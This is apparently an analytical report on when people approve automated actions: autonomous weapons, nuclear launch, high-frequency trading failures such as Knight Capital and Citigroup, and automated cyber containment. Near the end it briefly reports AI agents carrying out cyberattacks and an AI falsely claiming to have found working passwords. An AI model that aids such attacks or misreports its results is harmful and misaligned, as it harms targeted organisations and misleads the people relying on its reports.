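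The Pentagon is setting up an organisation to field more of these weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". By early December the command was still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October. The published plans cover equipment, careers and money, but do not specify who would approve an attack. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate committee's version of the command would have authority over operational testing.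 If Congress adopts that version, the organisation responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly would also help decide whether they are ready.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine closer to the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Suppose, for illustration, that staff need 5 minutes to detect and assess an attack and 5 more to reach and brief the president, and that missile crews need 5 minutes to receive an order and launch. The president would then have 15 minutes to decide before the land-based missile hit, and no time before the submarine's missile did. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide.

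The United States has kept human approval for nuclear launch, although the time pressure that led navies to automate close-in defence seems to apply here too. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and contained no means of verification.

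The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, so an AI system could still influence which options a president sees. The president would still have to approve a launch, but how well informed that decision was would depend partly on the software.

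### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had wrongly identified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

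Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the report, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But the case shows what a person can add in a few minutes, even without a better sensor than the computer. Petrov knew something about how wars start that nobody had written into the warning software. He also had a second source to consult, whereas the captain of the Vincennes acted on reports that nobody had checked against the ship's own data.

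### Why nuclear approval has survived

A mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm than mistaken fire from a Phalanx. A Phalanx that fires at nothing wastes ammunition, and one that hits a friendly aircraft may kill its crew. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, and a launch in response to a false alarm would probably bring real missiles in return. A wrong decision to wait is also terrible, but it need not remove the ability to respond.

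That is because some forces would survive a first strike. The United States keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, and they could retaliate hours or days after an attack. The 15 minutes in the example are a hard deadline for launching the missiles in silos before they are destroyed, but not for retaliating. A country that can retaliate without its silos has much longer to decide. For this reason former defence secretary William Perry argued that the United States should give up its land-based missiles, which put a president under pressure to act on a warning that might be false. A ship's crew cannot delay in this way when a missile is approaching, because they have to save the ship itself.

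Nuclear rivals are also each safer if the other's leaders take time to check a warning, so an American promise to keep people in control can benefit Russia or China without weakening the United States. In many other contests, a delay by one side only helps its opponent.

None of this makes a president's approval well informed. A president who had six minutes and relied on a single briefing could be as badly misled as the captain of the Vincennes. Forces that can survive an attack give the president more time to decide, but this helps only if the president is willing to use it.

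### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch than the United States did. It feared that a sudden strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order, so in 1985 it put into service Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, gives one of the fullest accounts.

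Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and equipment would check whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version without a crew but rejected it.

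Perimeter therefore combined preset limits with a form of approval, but junior officers would have given it knowing almost nothing beyond what had triggered the system. If they had orders to launch under those conditions, their approval might have been a formality. Outsiders cannot test how the officers would have behaved, and much about the system remains secret. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

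Yarynich defended the system as making a hasty launch less likely. He argued that automating part of the response gave leaders more time to decide, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his own death could wait to find out whether the first warning was false. The argument depended on the sensors not mistaking another disaster for a nuclear attack while the links were down, or on the bunker crew recognising the mistake if they did.

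## High-frequency trading and limits in place of approval

An exchange handles orders in the sequence they arrive, so high-frequency trading firms race to get their orders in first even when they all have the same information. Many of these firms are market makers, which means they offer to buy and sell the same share all day and earn the spread, the small gap between the two prices.

### From a signal to an order

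Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. A fund that holds the same shares and trades on an exchange in New Jersey is now worth more too. But a market maker's offer to sell the fund at the old price is still open. Other firms' programs try to buy at that price before the market maker's program can cancel the offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

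Each program receives the new price by cable or microwave link, calculates that the old offer is too cheap, checks its order against the firm's limits and sends it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes what happens next on a modern exchange. Gateways check that each message is valid, run risk checks and translate it for the exchange's computers. A sequencer puts messages about the same share into a single queue, and a matching engine processes them one at a time. The first order to buy gets the shares. Later orders fail, and so does the market maker's cancellation if it arrives after that first order.

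If a person had to approve an order just before the firm sent it, the exchange would still accept the order, but the shares would already be gone. The winner of a race most often beats the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Light travels at most 3 km in that time, which is why firms rent space next to exchanges and even on their roofs. Just pressing a key takes a person thousands of times as long as that margin.

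### Competition displaced the traders

No general rule ever required a person to approve every order. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). On the New York Stock Exchange, they displaced the floor specialists, who had each been responsible for orderly trading in particular shares.

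Regulation did favour automated trading. From 2007, American rules let traders bypass an exchange's best price unless a computer could trade at that price immediately. This put exchanges that relied on people at a disadvantage, but the rules did not forbid anyone to approve orders by hand.

The change made trading cheaper for investors, mostly in its early years. The race for speed is harder to justify. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losing to the others, but they all end up worse off. If one market maker went back to human approval while its rivals did not, faster firms could take its outdated offers before it changed them. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for years usually has time for a person to check the order.

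### How often firms race

Public market data show who won a race to trade, but they omit failed attempts and so don't show that anyone lost. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago futures exchange CME, has this limitation. Orders there often arrive microseconds apart, but the public feed does not show whether traders were racing or the exchange had released several orders together.

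Aquilina and colleagues got around this with the help of Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange for the shares in the FTSE 350 index. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. A single clock had timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the sender could no longer influence its speed.

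The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Either all of them were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others to cancel orders. Because how close counts as "almost the same time" is a judgement, the researchers repeated their calculations with windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

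"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of the trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, because the exchange's computers vary a little in speed.

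The average race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner would have lost money if the shares were valued at the market price one second later. But the small amounts add up for investors, because market makers charge a wider spread to cover their losses to snipers. The researchers put this cost at about 0.5 basis points (0.005 per cent) of the value traded, or roughly £50 on a £1 million trade. They estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent.

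Their worldwide estimate for shares is about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is less certain than the British results because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to markets with different rules. The sums are large enough to explain why firms spend so much on speed, but most households wouldn't notice them.

### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

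On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. According to their report, published as the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent.

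The investigators traced the fall partly to one large investor, which began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The investor had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

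Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If such trading raised volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would double its sales from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, although real demand had not changed. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent, according to passages of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

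One second later, an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says the safeguard is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. During the pause, traders can submit new orders, including orders to buy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover. The investor's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

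CME Group (2010) credited the pause with allowing the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to find out what had gone wrong, so it probably helped by breaking the cycle in which programs reacted to each other's trades.

The pause applied only to the futures contract. Trading in many individual shares was breaking down at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short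 after major news.

The sale may not have been the only cause. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing E-Mini orders he intended to cancel. American prosecutors said his trading had contributed to the crash. Whether or not it did, the investor's staff had approved the sale as a whole without setting a minimum price at which the program could sell.

### Knight Capital and 45 minutes without a stop

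Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

The error began with Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with this setting on, seven servers handled them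 correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which, without the counter, kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read the emails.

Trading began at 9:30, and the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. The monitoring screen did not show them the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven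 servers that had been working properly, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning, so it added about $148 million a minute on average. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The table shows estimates of what a stop would have saved, assuming that the positions grew steadily and that the loss stayed at 7 per cent of their value.

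| What stops the router | Time until it stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cap of $2 million | Less than 1 second | $0.14 million |
| Automatic cap of $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |

The account also held positions from other sources, so a cap of $2 million might have stopped trading on ordinary days. But even a cap of $200 million would have prevented about 97 per cent of the loss. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically at a set profit or loss.

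Human approval would have helped before trading began. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server and prevented the incident. Knight did not need to install the code faster than its competitors, so the delay for a check would have mattered little. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

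### Citigroup and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London approved a mistaken order, although no rival or physical event required a decision within seconds. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

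One field should have revealed the mistake by showing the basket's value. But an outside data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who expected to see 58 million. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings. At one second per warning, reading the list would have taken about 12 minutes. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

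Sixty-five of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large financial firms in Britain. These blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. Missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion.

The other $189 billion went to a program that divides large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. Its automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed something wrong and cancelled the rest at 9:10, about 14 minutes after approving the order. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4 per cent in a broad index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

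Automatic limits therefore stopped most of what approval had failed to stop, but they had gaps too. The largest hard block applied to each share separately and allowed up to $2 billion in each, so a basket of 349 shares could in theory reach nearly $700 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of the whole basket since 2013. A similar limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

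Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15 per cent. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 per cent during the turbulent markets of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

The people who were supposed to catch the error afterwards also failed to do so in time. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

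### The limits that replaced approval

Most safeguards in markets are now limits that people set beforehand. They differ in who sets them and what they can miss.

| Safeguard | Who sets the limit | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | The broker | Before an order enters the market | Mistakes that stay within the limits |
| EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading | The trading firm and the exchange | Before and during trading | Mistakes that resemble normal trading |
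| Kill switch | The firm, broker or exchange | When a person or a monitoring program triggers it | Trades already made |
| US price bands | The exchanges, with SEC approval | When one share's price moves too far | Mistakes that barely move the price |
| US market-wide halt | The exchanges, with SEC approval | When the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Trouble in a few shares, or a sudden rise |

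The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over them. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, which they can review later. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

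The rule leaves the exact limits to the broker, so a broker can satisfy it on paper and still have weak controls. Before its software failed, Knight had concluded that it complied, but it had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists problems that FINRA's examiners still find. Some firms set unreasonable limits or rely on another company's controls without understanding them. It also advises firms to make sure temporary changes to limits expire, which Citigroup had failed to do in London.

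The EU's MiFID II directive has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Firms must limit the price, value and number of the orders that their programs send, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time. Under the EU rules, a firm's system must also disable a program after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it on again. This requirement is well suited to errors like Knight's, in which a program kept repeating the same action.

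EU rules also require firms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. When a person operates it, it works as a veto and has the same weaknesses as the veto in Patriot. Using it can also do harm. For example, a firm that has bought shares may be left with a large risk if the switch cancels its order to sell matching futures.

Price bands block trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For large American companies the band is usually 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC linked Knight to price moves of more than 5 per cent in only 75 of the 154 shares, so a 5 per cent band might have missed many of its mistaken trades. Pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times,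 many of them in funds whose underlying shares were still trading, which made the funds harder to value.

Market-wide halts give people more time. Under current American rules, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day. These rules would probably have halted the market during the Flash Crash, when the indices fell by about 9 to 10 per cent in total. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

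Halts may also encourage selling, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. The thresholds, 5 and 7 per cent, were so close together that the market reached the second soon after trading resumed.

### Slowing the race

Exchanges could also change the rules so that traders gain less from being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price.

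Suppose a market maker offers a share at £10.00 and news raises its value to £10.05. On a continuous exchange, the fastest buyer pays £10.00 and gains 5 pence. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel the offer. If it doesn't, all the buyers who saw the news compete for the share and bid the price up towards £10.05, so a firm gains nothing by arriving a few microseconds before the others.

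The best evidence for this design is Aquilina and colleagues' estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. But they inferred this from races on a continuous exchange and did not test a batch auction. The figure also depends on competition passing the savings on to investors. Exchanges have shown little enthusiasm for batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that profit from speed have a strong incentive to keep the present system, so slow adoption is weak evidence that batch auctions work badly.

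Speed bumps delay orders on their way to the matching engine. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays them by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through about 60 km of coiled cable. IEX's computers can update the price of certain orders without this delay, so a sniper's order arrives too late to trade at the old price. Ordinary orders get less protection, because the delay holds up the market maker's cancellation as much as the sniper's order.

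Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would take an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel. Critics object that a market maker could then advertise a good price and withdraw it when an investor tries to accept. In the United States, the CFTC allowed such a delay for some futures in 2019, but the SEC rejected one for shares in 2020.

None of these delays is long enough for a person to approve an order. Many exchanges hold longer auctions at the start and end of the day, but people can miss those deadlines too. The PRA describes a case from May 2018 in which a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and got one part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction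 had ended, because their system listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### AI agents with trading accounts

AI agents have recently begun to trade for ordinary investors. The American broker Robinhood says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for agents since May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would run a customer's strategy in the background and trade when certain conditions are met. These customers do not usually need to trade within microseconds, so many of their trades could wait for approval. They may give up approving trades simply because they do not want to be asked each time.

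*Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes how a limit set in advance can have unexpected results. An executive tells an agent to keep shares in her employer below 25 per cent of a portfolio worth £1 million. The shares are worth £250,000. When she moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent does not monitor, the shares make up 31 per cent of the holdings it does monitor, so the agent sells some.

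The sale may surprise her if she moved the cash for an unrelated reason. But if she knew the company was about to report bad results and moved the cash to trigger the sale, she may have committed insider dealing without ordering a trade. If the agent had a vaguer instruction, such as to manage the shares "prudently", it would be even harder to tell which decisions were hers.

Financial firms still seem to use AI agents mostly for advice. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Most of this use supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results describe only the firms that took part and cover financial services in general, not just trading.

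Regulators have so far relied largely on existing rules. In November 2026 four British regulators said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). The FCA plans to work with the industry and AI companies on a framework that would cover an agent's identity and how much authority a customer can give it. It has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms would then have to report some mistakes that their limits caught in time, as well as those that caused losses.

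## Automated cyber defence and review after the action

In cyber defence, containment means cutting off a machine, an account or a connection to stop an intrusion from spreading. A completed share sale is usually final, but a security team can reconnect a laptop that its software has wrongly cut off, so companies can let software contain a suspected intrusion first and have people check the decision afterwards.

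### From the first alert to an isolated machine

Microsoft's security software, Defender, collects signals from a customer's computers, accounts and email. According to Microsoft's documentation, a feature called automatic attack disruption combines these signals into a single incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and cuts them off if there is strong enough evidence that the attack is real.

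Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker.

| Time | Step | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software judges the attack real and chooses to isolate the machine | 102 |
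| 09:25:16 | It starts the isolation | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The machine can reach only Defender's own services | 128 |
| Later | An analyst finds the machine isolated and reads the record | – |

The software spent most of the 128 seconds reaching a decision and 26 seconds carrying it out. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and secure lasting access. That is plausible, but nobody knows how quickly an analyst would have responded, and Microsoft chose this case to promote a new feature. One part of Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22. The intruder may therefore have had between one minute and almost an hour before the first alert, so earlier detection might have saved more time than faster containment.

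The software has several ways to contain an attack, and they cause different amounts of disruption if the alert is false.

| Action | What it stops | What a false alarm interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Traffic from a suspicious address | Legitimate work from that address |
| Disable an account | Use of a stolen login | Everything the employee needs to log in for |
| Isolate a machine | Nearly all of the machine's network traffic | Most work on that machine |

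Blocking a single account may not stop an attack. At QNET, malicious code was already running on the machine, so disabling the employee's account would not have stopped it. Microsoft reports that in an older case, attackers tried to encrypt a company's devices about half an hour after becoming active. Defender had contained the account they were using, but they tried again later that day with other accounts.

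Defender then marks the incident with a yellow banner and lists its actions. Microsoft says analysts can re-enable an account or release a machine from that list. Isolation also ends automatically after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. So if nobody reviews the case, a false alarm can't keep an employee offline forever, but a machine the attacker still controls may come back online.

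Other software can undo containment too. Microsoft warns that a program which regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees could reactivate one that Defender has just disabled.

### What Defender does without asking

Microsoft Defender originally waited for approval before removing a malicious file. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, gives three reasons for changing this. One was that some customers had remained at risk because approval requests waited a long time for an answer. The other two, more accurate detection and a new way to undo the removal, had nothing to do with speed.

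The post also says that customers on full automation had 40 per cent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels. Customers chose their own settings, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The figure does not count harmless files that the software removed by mistake.

According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, customers who joined before 16 August 2020 and never sorted their devices into groups kept the approval setting instead of moving to the new default. If nobody answers an approval request within seven days, Defender treats it as rejected. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) points out that a company with this setting may have spent years detecting malware and letting the proposed removals expire. Everywan sells round-the-clock monitoring, so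 it benefits if customers worry about this.

At the end of August 2026, the documentation described these defaults:

| Defender's action | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|
| Investigate an alert | No |
| Remove a malicious file, for newer customers | No |
| Remove a malicious file, for the older customers described above | Yes |
| Extend an investigation to ten or more devices | Yes |
| Contain a machine or account during an attack | No |

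A customer who requires approval for file removals still gets automatic containment. Microsoft says that exempting a group of devices from containment means setting the group to "no automated response". An administrator who chose the approval setting could easily believe that it also covered containment.

Microsoft has continued to reduce the role of approval. *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Similarity Clusters in AIR* announced that Microsoft's email security product would "automatically approve" the removals it proposes. No person approves them, although a log might still list them as approved. Under *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), analysts could no longer manually start an automated investigation on a device from September 2026. Everywan notes that Microsoft doesn't say in the announcement that pending approvals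 or the undo function will disappear.

Customers can also add approval through other software. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Default Settings* describes an approval setting that covers both isolating a machine and ending its isolation. Requiring approval to end isolation makes sense if the danger is reconnecting a machine too early.

Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, write that leading cyber defence products used to rely on rules set by the customer's staff, but now also use AI components that increasingly replace those rules. The limits on automatic action therefore depend more on what the vendor considers safe for a typical customer.

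### What NIST leaves to people

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, says organisations should consider letting software automatically quarantine malware or move an infected machine to a separate network. It recommends more strongly that they allow their staff to choose and carry out containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic measures.

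NIST says that senior leaders may hold the authority for high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service, but it does not list which actions need approval. It names factors for setting priorities, including how important the affected system is and how easily the organisation can recover. Staff can use these factors to write criteria in advance, which makes manual containment faster.

A team may deliberately wait before shutting an intruder out, and steer them into a closed test environment to watch what they do and gather evidence. NIST warns that this is dangerous because the intruder may break into other systems in the meantime, and advises asking the legal department first.

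### How fast intruders move

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the period between first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. It says the average was a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

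An analyst who sees an alert at once can often act within 29 minutes, but not within 27 seconds. The QNET response would also have been too slow for the quickest intruder. The average doesn't show how many intrusions were very fast or very slow. CrowdStrike sells software that responds automatically, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fast attacks.

In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and another takes over. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the second group need not do anything in those 22 seconds. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of investigations by Mandiant, a security firm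 owned by Google.

These figures measure hand-offs, not moves to another machine, so they do not confirm CrowdStrike's. Google and CrowdStrike both sell security services, so neither is a disinterested source, and both mostly see the customers and victims who come to them.

Many intrusions are slow. Mandiant found that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs. Faster approval would make little difference in such cases, because nobody knows there is anything to approve. In a case described by Microsoft (2026), Defender raised alerts on the first day of an attack and contained five stolen accounts on the second. Analysts had time to intervene before the containment if they were reading the alerts.

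### When AI runs the attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the attackers still required human approval at a few points before going further. The AI sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

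SANS, which trains security staff, held a debriefing on another attack run by an AI agent. The victim, which SANS does not name, said that the agent issued about 20,000 commands and that four days passed between its first reconnaissance and the full attack. If it issued all of them in those four days, it averaged one every 17 seconds. Nobody could have examined each command as it came in, but the defenders had days to notice the attack and cut off the agent's access.

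SANS also estimates that AI completes certain steps of an attack about 47 times as fast as people. Its human benchmark of 60 to 79 minutes comes partly from CrowdStrike's 2023 figures. Compared with the 29-minute average for 2025, the same AI would be only about 17 to 23 times as fast. The AI figures come partly from MIT research and from tests of Horizon3.ai's own product, which took full control of a system in about a minute. The MIT research comes from outside the security industry, but a test network may be easier to attack than a company with working defences.

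### When acting at once pays

Suppose a company's software examines a million events a day, of which 10 belong to real intrusions. It detects 99 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. This gives about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alerts are real. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alert, the company would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to check them all.

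To decide whether the software should act at once, let *p* be the chance that the alert is real and *C* the cost of a false containment. *L* is the loss the company avoids by not waiting for a person, which is usually less than the total damage an intruder could do. Acting at once gains *L* if the alert is real and costs *C* if it is false, so it pays on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C)

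This assumes that a person who had time to check would decide correctly. With *L* at $50,000, the threshold depends heavily on the machine.

| | Laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false containment (C) | $500 | $500,000 |
| Loss avoided by not waiting (L) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Act at once if the chance of a real attack exceeds | about 1% | about 91% |

Containing a laptop after every alert would roughly break even. Each day, the company would avoid about $495,000 in losses and spend about $500,000 on false alarms. If all the alerts concerned production servers, the false alarms would cost about $500 million a day.

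A second, independent check makes alerts much more reliable. If it confirms 90 per cent of the real intrusions but only 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. The chance that a confirmed alert is real rises to 47 per cent, which is far higher than required for a laptop but still much too low for the server.

Microsoft says, based on its own data, that at least 99 per cent of its containment decisions are correct. Software that acts only in the clearest cases can be right that often and still miss many attacks, so the figure does not show what share of attacks is detected. The company in the example would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 a day to one every ten days to reach 99 per cent without missing more intrusions.

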